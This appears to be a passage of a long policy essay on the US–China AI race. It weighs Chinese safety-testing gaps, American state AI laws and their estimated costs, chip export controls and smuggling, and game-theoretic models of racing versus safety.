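Anthropic counted 3 leading Chinese labs out of 13 that had published any safety evaluation. More recently, the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the 857 models, or 3.6%, that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only nine of those 31 had results by the day of release, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. No major Chinese developer had published tests of a frontier text model that covered cyberattacks, biological risks and loss of control.

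The 3.6% probably exaggerates the contrast with the United States. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American companies, which publish safety reports for some of their major models but not for every release. Chinese companies may also test privately. The finding about frontier models is more worrying, because those are the models that most need testing. DeepSeek's poor result on malicious requests came from testing one model with one trick, but Anthropic also cites an independent assessment from April 2026 in which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests about chemical, biological and nuclear weapons far more often than leading American models did.

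There are signs of change in China. Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 (the numbers needed to run the model) because of its hacking capabilities, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A state-backed testing body added frontier risks to its safety benchmark in February 2026. In September the Chinese government published a new safety framework, which warned that AI's accelerating progress might take it beyond human control, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026). But the framework imposes no duties based on a model's capabilities. And Eric Xu, a chairman of Huawei, suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up until they can "also feel the risks".

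The Communist Party's political controls also weaken safety work. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* reports that independent research on AI safety in China has almost no money, although the country has hundreds of billionaires. Under the 2016 Charity Law, charities work under the leadership of the party, which doesn't want private donors to fund independent organisations. Secrecy is another problem. Colville's *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* notes that companies in China must report serious security incidents to the authorities but not to the public. Z.ai published a list of software flaws that its model had found, then took it down and said future findings would go through state databases. Colville adds that US federal law doesn't guarantee public disclosure either, though OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed several incidents.

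China regulates what models may say much more strictly than the United States does, but it requires less safety testing than the best American companies do voluntarily. Skipping tests may save Chinese companies some time. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August that some American labs were slowing releases over security risks while Chinese labs pressed ahead. Whether skipping tests matters to the race depends on how much time and money the tests take.

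### The moratorium and the state laws

Since Congress has passed no general law on AI safety, American opponents of regulation have mostly fought state laws. In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved the moratorium on state AI laws that lobbyists had promoted by citing the race with China. It was part of a large budget bill and would have lasted ten years, according to *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. That December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president can't repeal a state law.

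California's SB 53 came into force on 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect a year later. Both apply to the largest developers. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* summarises what such bills ask for. A company has to write and publish a safety policy, and must not punish employees who report breaches of it. It should test whether its models could hack critical infrastructure or help to make biological weapons, and tell the government if they can. Neither law requires developers to get the government's permission before releasing a model, which Chinese developers must do.

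### An estimate of the cost

Alexander also tried to estimate how much these laws would reduce the American lead. He put the annual budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, at about $5 million and $15 million. Allowing for higher salaries, he guessed that a company would spend $25 million on such tests. He expected training GPT-6, which OpenAI had not yet released, to cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so the tests would add at most 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that the real burden would be complexity, staff and delay, and suggested 1% of training costs. He added another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits.

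He then assumed that the United States had ten times as much computing power as China. If *r* is that ratio and rules raise the cost of training by a fraction *c*, the ratio falls to

*r* / (1 + *c*).

With *r* = 10 and *c* = 0.02, the advantage drops from 10 times to 9.8. Alexander thinks a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, which is longer than recent estimates of the American lead. But one can use his figures without accepting that. If the length of the lead grows with the logarithm of the compute ratio, the share of the lead that the rules cost is

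ln(1 + *c*) / ln *r*,

or about 0.9%. On a lead of nine months, that is a little over two days.

The result would hold even if the cost estimate were much too low. If the rules added 10% to the cost of training instead of 2%, they would shorten the nine-month lead by about 11 days. But Alexander acknowledges that costs can accumulate. Ten rules that each added 10% would multiply the cost of training by 2.6 and take almost four months off the lead. His figures support his conclusion only for the laws that states have passed so far.

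Delay is the weakest part of the calculation. Alexander's sources named it as one of the main burdens, and he converted it into a share of training costs. But people measure a lead in months, and a month's wait before release shortens the lead even if it adds little to spending on chips. If the developer keeps training its next model during the wait, the lead shrinks by one month and then holds steady. If all work has to stop, the lead shrinks again with each generation of models. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly avoid this problem because they require paperwork and reports rather than waiting. A law that made developers pause between models, as Amodei has proposed, would need a different estimate.

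Alexander also argues that safety rules might help the United States stay ahead. SB 53 makes developers describe how they protect their unreleased models from theft, and the theft of a model would shorten the American lead by far more than two days. Modest rules might also prevent an accident that would frighten Congress into passing much harsher ones. He points out that some of the people who worry most about a 1% cost, including Sacks, favour selling advanced chips to China, which he expects to damage the lead far more.

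### Three assumptions behind deregulation

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, goes further in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of giving up safety oversight in order to win, and argues that the policy makes sense only if deregulation produces a lasting lead, regulation slows innovation, and the resulting speed makes the country safer on balance.

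Abiri rejects all three. He disputes that a lead would last, pointing out that the difference in performance between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. Those figures compare test scores, and more recent estimates of the gap in months show it holding steady or growing. But his argument requires only that rivals copy most advances within a year, and on the evidence so far they do.

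Abiri draws his evidence on the cost of rules mainly from environmental regulation. He cites the economists Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde, who argued in 1995 that well-designed environmental rules can lead companies to innovations that repay the cost of compliance, and a later review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. This is useful evidence against the assumption that rules always slow an industry, but it is weaker evidence about AI, where a few months matter far more than in making cars or cement. Abiri's claim that environmental standards "created Tesla and BYD" also leaves out the large subsidies both companies received.

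His third objection, which is independent of the other two, is that rules against misuse protect a country from criminals and foreign agents who use its own models against it. If an American company drops its safeguards to save time, terrorists in any country and the Chinese government may benefit. Even if deregulation improved American AI, it could leave the United States less safe.

### The case against regulation at its best

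Opponents of regulation can accept Alexander's estimate but object that it covers only training costs, while the greatest burden of regulation may fall on the hospitals, schools and small companies that want to use AI. Alexander largely agrees. He cites Colorado's AI Act of 2024, which, as passed, required institutions that use AI in important decisions to assess it every year for discrimination, notify the people affected and let them appeal. A large developer would hardly notice these requirements, but a small clinic might decide not to use AI at all. Alexander thinks China's best chance of winning is in the practical use of AI.

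There is good evidence that rules can greatly slow the development of new products. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and colleagues, 2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared after the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018, and that the number of new apps fell by half. The expense of compliance paperwork alone would not have suggested losses this large. Phone apps have little in common with frontier models, but their developers are a fair comparison for the small businesses that build products on those models.

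Opponents of regulation can add that rules are easier to pass than to repeal. Fifty states might each pass a law that costs little to comply with, but a start-up would have to comply with all of them. On this view, opponents should resist such laws before the costs become visible. Qian has the opposite worry, that "get ahead first" will become a "permanent cudgel" against regulation. Both worries have some historical precedent.

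This argument is much better than the claim that safety tests will give China the lead, but it supports a different policy. Laws like Colorado's and the GDPR set human-rights limits, and their costs are no reason to oppose a safety law like SB 53. A single federal law could also replace fifty state laws without weakening protections.

China has rules of this kind too. SemiAnalysis found that China's binding rules mainly govern AI applications and their effects on users, and Alexander expects China to be strongest in applications. A Chinese bank customer has a legal right to refuse a decision made by software alone, much as a Coloradan would have had a right to appeal one. If such rules slow adoption, they should slow it in China too, unless officials enforce them only when it suits the government, which may well happen. But then China's advantage would come from courts and regulators that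 answer to the party, and an American legislature could not reproduce that advantage by repealing a privacy law.

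## Chip export controls

A government that fears an authoritarian lead in AI can try to slow its rival down instead of speeding itself up. The best AI chips are easier to restrict than ideas, which leak, or engineers, who change employers, because chips are physical objects that only a few companies can make, nearly all of them in the United States or in countries that cooperate with it. Withholding chips also doesn't require Americans to give up safety rules or rights.

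US officials have given three reasons for withholding technology: to keep American products from being used in human-rights abuses, to hold back China's armed forces, and to preserve a general American lead. Each reason justifies different controls, and a control that achieves one of these aims can fail to achieve another.

### Complicity, weapons and the general lead

In October 2019, the Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organisations to its Entity List on human-rights grounds. Americans need a licence to supply the foreign bodies on this list. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Certain Entities to the Entity List* (2019) describes the 28 as "implicated in human rights violations and abuses" in Xinjiang. Twenty were police bodies, including the regional Public Security Bureau and the Xinjiang Police College. The other eight were companies, among them Hikvision, SenseTime,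 Megvii and iFlytek. The department would refuse licences for most products by default. Wilbur Ross, then commerce secretary, said the listing would ensure that American technologies "are not used to repress defenseless minority populations", according to Radio Free Asia's *US Blacklists 28 Chinese Entities Citing Rights Abuses in Xinjiang*.

A seller who knows that a customer plans to use a product to harm people should refuse the sale, even if the customer can buy it elsewhere. By that standard, the listing succeeds if American products stay out of Xinjiang's police stations, whether or not the surveillance declines. Hikvision is still in business and is one of the suppliers of the camera upgrades that Chinese police are now buying.

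The Associated Press reported in September 2025 that American companies had for years sold technology to Chinese police, government agencies and surveillance companies, in deals worth billions of dollars. In 2009, IBM worked with a Chinese defence contractor, Huadi, on the design of a national policing system. The companies said they had complied with the law, including export controls. If they had, the law was too weak, because it let them sell computers and software to police forces whose purposes were publicly known. The sales also complicate the contrast between democratic and authoritarian AI, since American companies profited from some of the surveillance that American politicians now cite as a reason to develop AI faster.

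The controls of October 2022 were mainly about weapons. The preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) says that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions, improve autonomous systems and design nuclear weapons and missiles. It also mentions AI surveillance "without regard for basic human rights". The 2019 notice had named particular buyers, but the new rule required a licence to send powerful AI chips to anyone in China, and officials would refuse applications by default. They justified this breadth by citing "military-civil fusion", China's policy of removing barriers between civilian companies and the armed forces, which makes it hard to tell where a chip will end up. That difficulty is real, but the resulting rule also restricts civilian buyers such as hospitals.

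Three weeks earlier the White House had given a broader reason. Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, rejected the "sliding scale" under which the United States had tried to stay only a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. CNAS's *The Illusion of Controls* (2023) quotes the new aim, which was to "maintain as large of a lead as possible". On this view, any advanced chip sold to China does harm, even if a games studio buys it, because it adds to the country's total compute. The controls can also never be strict enough. The human-rights argument supports such a policy only indirectly, through the claim that a Chinese lead would endanger other countries.

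### From refusal to licences and back

In January 2025, the departing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing of advanced chips to the whole world, sorted countries into tiers, and placed export controls on the weights of some AI models. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The administration also warned that anyone using Huawei's Ascend chips "risks violating" American export law, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*.

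Trump then began to approve sales. He said in August 2025 that Nvidia and its competitor AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from high-end chip sales in China in exchange for export approvals, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Congress moves to limit advanced chip exports to China* (2025). None of the three reasons for export controls supports such a fee. For example, the fee doesn't reduce any help the chips give the Chinese army.

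In January 2026 the department stopped presuming that it would refuse licenses for the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip one generation behind the Blackwell series, and began to judge each application separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) limits an exporter's shipments of a given chip to China and Macau to half the number it has shipped to American customers. The exporter must also show that the sales won't delay American orders. The buyer has to screen anyone who uses the chips remotely, and an American laboratory has to test the chips before they leave the country. The screening is meant to keep the chips from forbidden users. The limit of one half preserves a relative lead, which is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan had rejected.

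The policy has since tightened again. The rule of November 2026 closed a gap in the controls, which had covered the sale of chips but not the rental of computing power. An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows that the centre will provide large amounts of compute to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explains that the exporter is presumed to know this if the data centre won't give enough information about its customers. Existing data centres that serve such companies have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and it formally abolishes the AI Diffusion Rule.

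Three bills would go further. Eastland, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, reports that congressional leaders agreed in early December to attach them to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and limit remote access to chips abroad. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a mechanism for tracking their location or checking inventories. The Match Act would restrict more of the machines China needs to make its own chips, after a period of negotiation with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan. None was law on 5 December. Nvidia has told investors it has stopped selling the H200 to China, although it earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips there in the three months to October.

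### The compute gap

The best evidence that the controls hurt China is how few AI chips it can make for itself. The research group Epoch AI has compared Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, with Nvidia. Epoch measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip that first shipped in 2022.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| AI chips expected in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
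| Computing power of the 2026 chips, in H100s | 880,000 | 23 million |
| Peak speed of the Ascend 950 and the Nvidia B300, in quadrillions of operations per second | 2 | 13.5 |

Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia this year, or at most 6% on the most favourable assumptions. Its main problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to a chip's processor. Huawei has relied on foreign memory that it stockpiled or smuggled. With only Chinese-made memory, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic memory supply in 2028, its output would reach about 11% of Nvidia's. Controls on chipmaking machines also prevent Huawei's manufacturer, SMIC, from printing circuits as densely as Nvidia's manufacturer does.

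Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), updated on 6 November, uses satellite pictures, the site's cooling equipment and other evidence to estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest data centre in the world, according to Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*. The gap is not due to a lack of electricity or to slow construction. The Chinese company Envision built the first 120 megawatts of another campus in the region in less than a year, at a fifth of the American cost, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*.

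A comparison of single sites may exaggerate the gap, because China can spread its chips over many places. Horinger's development zone alone has 62 data-centre projects. China also seems to waste some of the chips it has. Tencent has estimated that China's computing centres use less than 30% of their processors' capacity on average, according to ABC Color's *Mongolia Interior, la región china que pasa de la ganadería* (2026). If the best labs are short of chips while other centres are underused, part of the shortage comes from bad planning or bad software, which China could fix without new chips.

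Chinese buyers say the controls hurt them. Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company who called the impact of supplying restricted American chips to China "huge, really huge". But a Huawei executive has claimed that Chinese chipmakers have largely overcome the American curbs, according to Geopolitechs' *Huawei Executive*. Both have something to gain, since the buyer wants more American chips and Huawei sells the substitute. The buyer's statement is more credible because it admits a weakness and contradicts the official line.

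### Smuggled and rented chips

Huawei's output is only part of China's supply. Anthropic reports that US prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two other people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers with advanced chips to China. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China. He blamed a supply chain that reaches "our customers' customers' customer" and denied that Nvidia broke export law or knowingly diverted anything (*Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing*, The Korea Times, 2026).

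Much of the questioning concerned Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore, according to KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026). Nvidia's general counsel put Megaspeed on a no-sale list in June 2025, after its shipments could not all be inspected. Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips and was still investigating, as is the Justice Department. KIOS reported that senators also asked about his affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials link to Chinese intelligence. He said he had not believed she was a spy and had given her no confidential information. Several senators told him they did not believe him, and House members said the general counsel had contradicted him the day before.

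Huang's admission confirms that smuggling happens but not how much of it there is, and it came late. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of swearing there was no evidence of smuggling when newspapers had already reported it (Hendrix (2026), in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). His point about complicated supply chains is a weaker excuse because chips can be tracked. An industry group that includes Nvidia had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but in the week of the hearing Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install its tracking software.

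Chinese companies could also rent American chips legally. In January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds, and that Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of data centres, much of it for Chinese companies. By 2026, according to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, ByteDance and Alibaba were training their best models in South-East Asia on chips that cannot legally be sold to them in China.

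The November rule could end most of this, but it has gaps. Its threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that data centres count together if they share resources or workloads, so a company can't avoid the threshold by splitting the training of one large model across small data centres. It could still rent separate clusters for separate jobs. The rule also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that picks the next video or product. ByteDance needs many chips for that purpose, and an inspector would have trouble telling whether a cluster that recommends videos also trains a language model.

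### Why the models are closer than the chips

If Nvidia's output is about 25 times Huawei's, it is surprising that the best Chinese models trail the American ones by only four to nine months. Scott Alexander's rule of thumb, that ten times as much compute is worth a lead of one to two years, helps to show how surprising. If a tenfold advantage is worth *m* months, a *k*-fold advantage is worth

*m* log₁₀ *k*.

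If a tenfold advantage gives a lead of 12 to 24 months, a 25-fold advantage should put the United States 17 to 34 months ahead. On the same assumption, a lead of four to nine months corresponds to an advantage of only 1.5 to 6 times.

Several things could explain the difference. Chinese labs use American chips they bought earlier, smuggled or rented. Distillation lets them learn from models they could not have trained themselves. Nvidia also sells to the whole world, so comparing its output with Huawei's exaggerates the difference in compute between American and Chinese labs. Finally, compute may matter less than the rule of thumb implies. Tighter controls would probably work if the first two explanations are right, but would probably disappoint if the last one is.

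Anthropic relies on the first two. It cites a study estimating that stricter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. By Alexander's rule of thumb, that advantage would produce a lead of 12 to 25 months, almost exactly what Anthropic forecasts. The forecast is reasonable if the rule is right, but the present gap is a reason to doubt it. Nobody has yet observed the effect of closing the loopholes.

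Chinese developers are also learning to use Chinese chips. In December 2026 TechNode reported that DeepSeek already serves much of the live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model on Huawei's Ascend 950. Running a model is easier than training one, though, and US officials and journalists have reported that DeepSeek used banned American chips to train its latest model as of May. Meituan, a Chinese delivery company, says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* expected Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for some years, because the software for Chinese ones is unstable and badly documented, but to train on Chinese chips at extra cost when they had to. The controls therefore act more to raise the cost of Chinese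 AI development than to stop it, though a high enough cost can still decide who is ahead.

### Huang's case for selling

Huang has long argued that restrictions only help Huawei, because Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia will pay Huawei, write their software for its chips and eventually sell the result to everyone else. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), by a former congressman, supports this with a precedent. In 1998 he and his colleagues put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers then built satellites without American parts, and the American industry lost business. He sees the same thing happening with chips now, because Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

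The satellite precedent is a good one, but an important difference is that foreign companies could already build satellites, while China still can't make enough advanced memory. The foreign companies that could supply it or the best chipmaking machines are in countries that mostly cooperate with the United States. Huawei's sales are limited by how many chips it can make, so letting Nvidia back in would not obviously reduce them. But Huawei would lose some of its pricing power and, more importantly, the customers who now have to find the faults in its software, which is the most convincing part of Huang's argument.

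Anthropic replies that Beijing began investing heavily in chips years before the controls. The executive who called the effect of American chips "huge" also dismissed the worry that importing them would slow China's progress towards self-sufficiency. If he is right, China would buy Nvidia's chips while continuing to build Huawei's.

The disagreement is largely about how long the AI contest will last. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, exporting three million H200s to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Selling the chips gives China that power now in exchange for possibly delaying Huawei later. That is a very bad trade if, as Anthropic believes, the next two years will largely decide the contest. It is much easier to defend if the contest lasts for decades and the outcome depends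 on whose chips the world uses to build AI.

Some supporters of sales also think that a China dependent on American chips would be easier to influence. Threatening to stop future shipments would give Washington some leverage, but it could not take back chips already delivered, which keep working for years.

In December, Huang conceded to the senators that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics", and agreed that the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Senator Jim Banks reminded him that a year earlier Nvidia had lobbied against a bill to give American buyers priority in buying those chips.

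### Which chips the police need

Even controls that preserve an American lead may do little for people under surveillance. Chinese police built their camera network in the mid-2010s, before the 2022 rule, and a program that matches faces is small enough to run on a cheap chip inside the camera. Some military uses also need little hardware. Hürriyet Daily News' *Nvidia chief acknowledges chip smuggling to China* cites a CNBC report that a Chinese satellite company trained a model to analyse images on 16 Nvidia A800s, a weaker chip that Nvidia stopped selling in 2023. Limits on large clusters would not have prevented training on so few chips. CNBC linked the company's satellites to Iranian surveillance of American bases.

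Language models need far more computing power, so chip controls might limit their use for mass surveillance. A rough calculation shows how much. A model performs about two operations per parameter for every token (a fragment of a word or image) that it reads. If it uses *N* parameters per token and reads *T* tokens a second, on chips with a peak speed of *P* operations a second of which it achieves a share *u*, it needs

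2*NT* / (*uP*)

chips. Suppose a billion people each write 2,000 tokens a day, and a model that uses 10 billion parameters reads all of it. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and might achieve 40% of that. The police would then need about 1,200 H100s, or 1.5% of the capacity at Horinger. A model ten times as large would need 12,000. No plausible export control will stop the Chinese state from reading its citizens' messages with a decent model.

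For video, the same model would need about 3,600 H100s to look at one picture a second, at 250 tokens a picture, from each of the at least 290,000 cameras in Pudong, a district of Shanghai. If the whole country had as many cameras per person, it would need about 900,000, slightly more than Huawei's output for 2026. The new tenders for camera upgrades are far smaller than this would require. A district that spent 10 million yuan entirely on Huawei's best chips could buy about 70, at the $20,000 each that Epoch AI assumes. A shortage that keeps chips expensive therefore does restrain this kind of surveillance.

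The restraint is temporary, though, because the estimates could easily fall by a factor of ten if the police looked at one picture every ten seconds, or used a simple program to pick out the pictures worth a closer look. The government also decides who gets scarce chips. In a country with no independent courts or press, the police can get them first, and universities and small companies will be the first to run short. A control that covers the whole country may therefore deprive almost everyone in China of computing power before it deprives the people whose conduct justified it.

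For existing surveillance, the 2019 approach of restricting exports to listed police bodies and their suppliers fits the human-rights rationale better. It can cover cameras, storage and software as well as advanced chips. However, it applies only to the listed organizations, and most of them have alternatives to American products.

### Denial and the race

Export controls could replace acceleration, since they can lengthen America's lead without American developers moving faster. The December hearing showed that people with opposite views on acceleration can support export controls. The committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said there would be a winner in the race for machine intelligence and that "losing this race is not an option". Warren, who supports all three bills, wants to "rein in unlimited development of artificial intelligence". A longer lead would help America win the race, as Scott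 wants, and would give Warren's side an answer to the objection that regulation lets China catch up. It would also give American developers time to work on safety, though export controls don't require them to use it that way.

Denying China chips also speeds up American labs. The factories that make the best chips can't meet demand, so a chip that doesn't go to China goes to another customer, often an American AI company. The bill that Banks proposed in Congress last year would have put American buyers first, and the Commerce Department's H200 rule forbids exports that would delay their orders. Anyone who supports chip controls to slow AI down everywhere should want some limit on American developers as well.

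Export controls give China more reason to race, but they also make racing harder. When the US government announces that it wants as large a lead as possible, Chinese leaders have good reason to conclude that it means to keep them behind for good, whatever they do about human rights. For the rest of this decade, the shortage of chips will probably matter more than the extra motivation. Epoch AI does not expect Huawei to close the gap by 2030. After that, the motivation could matter more, since China might have both its own supply of chips and a lasting belief that it can't rely on anyone else's.

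Controls on sales to abusive police forces carry less of this risk. Refusing to equip the police in Xinjiang barely affects China's ability to compete in frontier AI. Beijing could also, in principle, get that restriction lifted by ending the abuse, whereas ending the abuse would not lift controls meant to keep China behind.

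## Whether racing is the right response

Even if an authoritarian lead in AI would be dangerous, that alone doesn't mean democracies should hurry. A country that develops AI faster is more likely to finish first, but it has less time to make its systems safe. The remedy premise depends on how much speed improves the country's chances of finishing first, and the cost premise depends on whether that improvement is worth the added risk.

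### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this trade-off. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster that is equally bad for every team.

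A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between them. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, and that capabilities fall at random between 0 and *µ*. (A large *µ* means that skill matters more than cutting corners.) A team that reduces its safety by a small amount *ε* raises its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *se* more to it than losing to an equally careful rival, so its expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. But with *n* teams it would have won 1/*n* of the time anyway, and in those cases it has made its own AI more dangerous, at a cost of *ε*/*n*. The gain equals the cost when

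*s* = *µ* / (*en*).

If this comes to 1 or more, the teams take full precautions. Otherwise, safety falls as hostility grows or more teams join.

For two teams and *µ* = 1, the model's formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | High hostility (*e* = 1) | Moderate hostility (*e* = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
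| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Halving the hostility lowers the risk in every row. More surprisingly, the risk is lowest when the teams know least, because a team that knows its rival is close has a reason to cut corners. The percentages come from arbitrary units and are not forecasts. The important point is that the danger in the model comes from reasonable people responding to each other, none of whom wants a disaster.

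### One country's choice

A single country faces the same trade-off, which is easier to see with some invented numbers. Its own side winning safely is worth 1 to it, a rival winning safely is worth *v* (the model's 1 − *e*), and a catastrophe is worth 0. If the country goes slowly, it has a 70% chance of winning, and whoever wins has a 95% chance of avoiding catastrophe. If it races, it has a 90% chance of winning, but the chance of avoiding catastrophe falls to 80%. Going slowly is then worth

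0.95(0.7 + 0.3*v*),

and racing is worth

0.8(0.9 + 0.1*v*).

Racing is better only if *v*, the value the country places on a rival's safe victory relative to its own, is below about 0.27.

Racing lowers the chance of a safe rival victory from 28.5% to 8% and raises the chance of catastrophe from 5% to 20%. Two people can agree on all these probabilities and still disagree about racing, because *v* depends on what they think the rival would do after winning. Someone who expects permanent tyranny will put *v* near 0, while someone who expects China to dominate the AI industry but let other countries govern themselves will probably put it well above 0.27.

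Even when *v* is 0, racing leads by only 0.055 (0.72 to 0.665). The example doesn't include any loss of rights, and a loss of liberty at home worth more than that margin on the same scale would outweigh the advantage.

The example's most important omission is the rival's reaction. If the rival speeds up too, and the country's chance of winning falls back to 70%, racing has quadrupled the risk of catastrophe for no gain. Even for a country that puts *v* at 0, racing makes sense only if it raises the chance of winning above about 83%.

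The example also leaves out a consideration that favours racing. It assumes that a given pace produces the same level of safety whoever wins, but in the model only the winner's own precautions matter. If a rival's AI would be safe only half the time, whatever the country did, going slowly would be worth 0.665 + 0.15*v* and racing 0.72 + 0.05*v*, so racing would be better for any *v* below 0.55. Since Chinese developers publish so few safety tests, this is one of the better reasons an American could give for trying to finish first.

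The race in the example is also a single decision with one winner. Real governments can speed up one year and slow down the next, and a country that comes second may catch up.

### The case against racing

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum define a country as racing when the wish to build AGI before anyone else drives its decisions about frontier AI. They say advocates of racing see the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. The table shows how one country would value the possible outcomes on that view, and how Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum revise those values.

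| | As advocates see it | As revised |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 |
| It races and its rival doesn't | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| Its rival races and it doesn't | 0 | 0 |

The paper lowers the value of a mutual race because it would be so dangerous, and the value of racing alone because the winner might not be able to dominate anyone. It concludes that racing is no longer the dominant strategy, but this is true only of strict dominance. Under the revised payoffs, racing is still better if the rival races and no worse if it doesn't, so a country with any doubt that its rival will refrain should race.

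The argument therefore depends on considerations that the revised column leaves out. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing makes the rival more likely to race, so the country can't treat the rival's choice as fixed. They also say in a footnote that human extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance. If so, a mutual race could be worse than losing, and a country might do better to hold back even if its rival raced.

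They think a race is so dangerous partly because it makes safety tests less useful. They draw on the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who compares the most capable AI a developer can handle safely with the most capable AI it has built. When tests show that the developer is about to build something it can't handle, it has to be able to stop. A country committed to racing can't, so it gains little from finding out that a model is dangerous. Laws and treaties also take time to negotiate, and better AI does little to speed them up.

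Rendall and colleagues group the dangers of a race into three: the United States could lose it, it could lead to war, or people could lose control of AI. The risk of war comes partly from a government's fear that its rival's AI will soon find its submarines and mobile missiles, leaving it unable to retaliate after a nuclear attack. That fear could lead the government to strike early in a crisis, even if the AI could not find those weapons. And because nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, both sides might expect to win.

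Rendall and colleagues admit there are reasons to doubt that this would happen. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces, even from superintelligence. Leaders may also dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they would hesitate to bomb a nuclear power's data centres. But a leader who believes that the first country to build superintelligence will rule the world has much less reason to hesitate, so advocates of racing make a race more dangerous by spreading that belief.

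Winning the race may also bring less advantage than supporters of racing expect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite a five-level scale of computer security on which AI companies generally reach level 2 or 3, while only level 5 would keep out the best-equipped states. A rival that can steal a model and has the chips to run it doesn't need to win the race, and faster development gives it a more capable model to steal.

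A serious argument against slowing down is that it could also slow safety research. Researchers can't learn how to control advanced AI by studying weak models, and capable models may do much of the safety research themselves. Amodei agrees about the past, writing that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But he calls today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight", and if he is right, developers should spend longer studying the ones they have.

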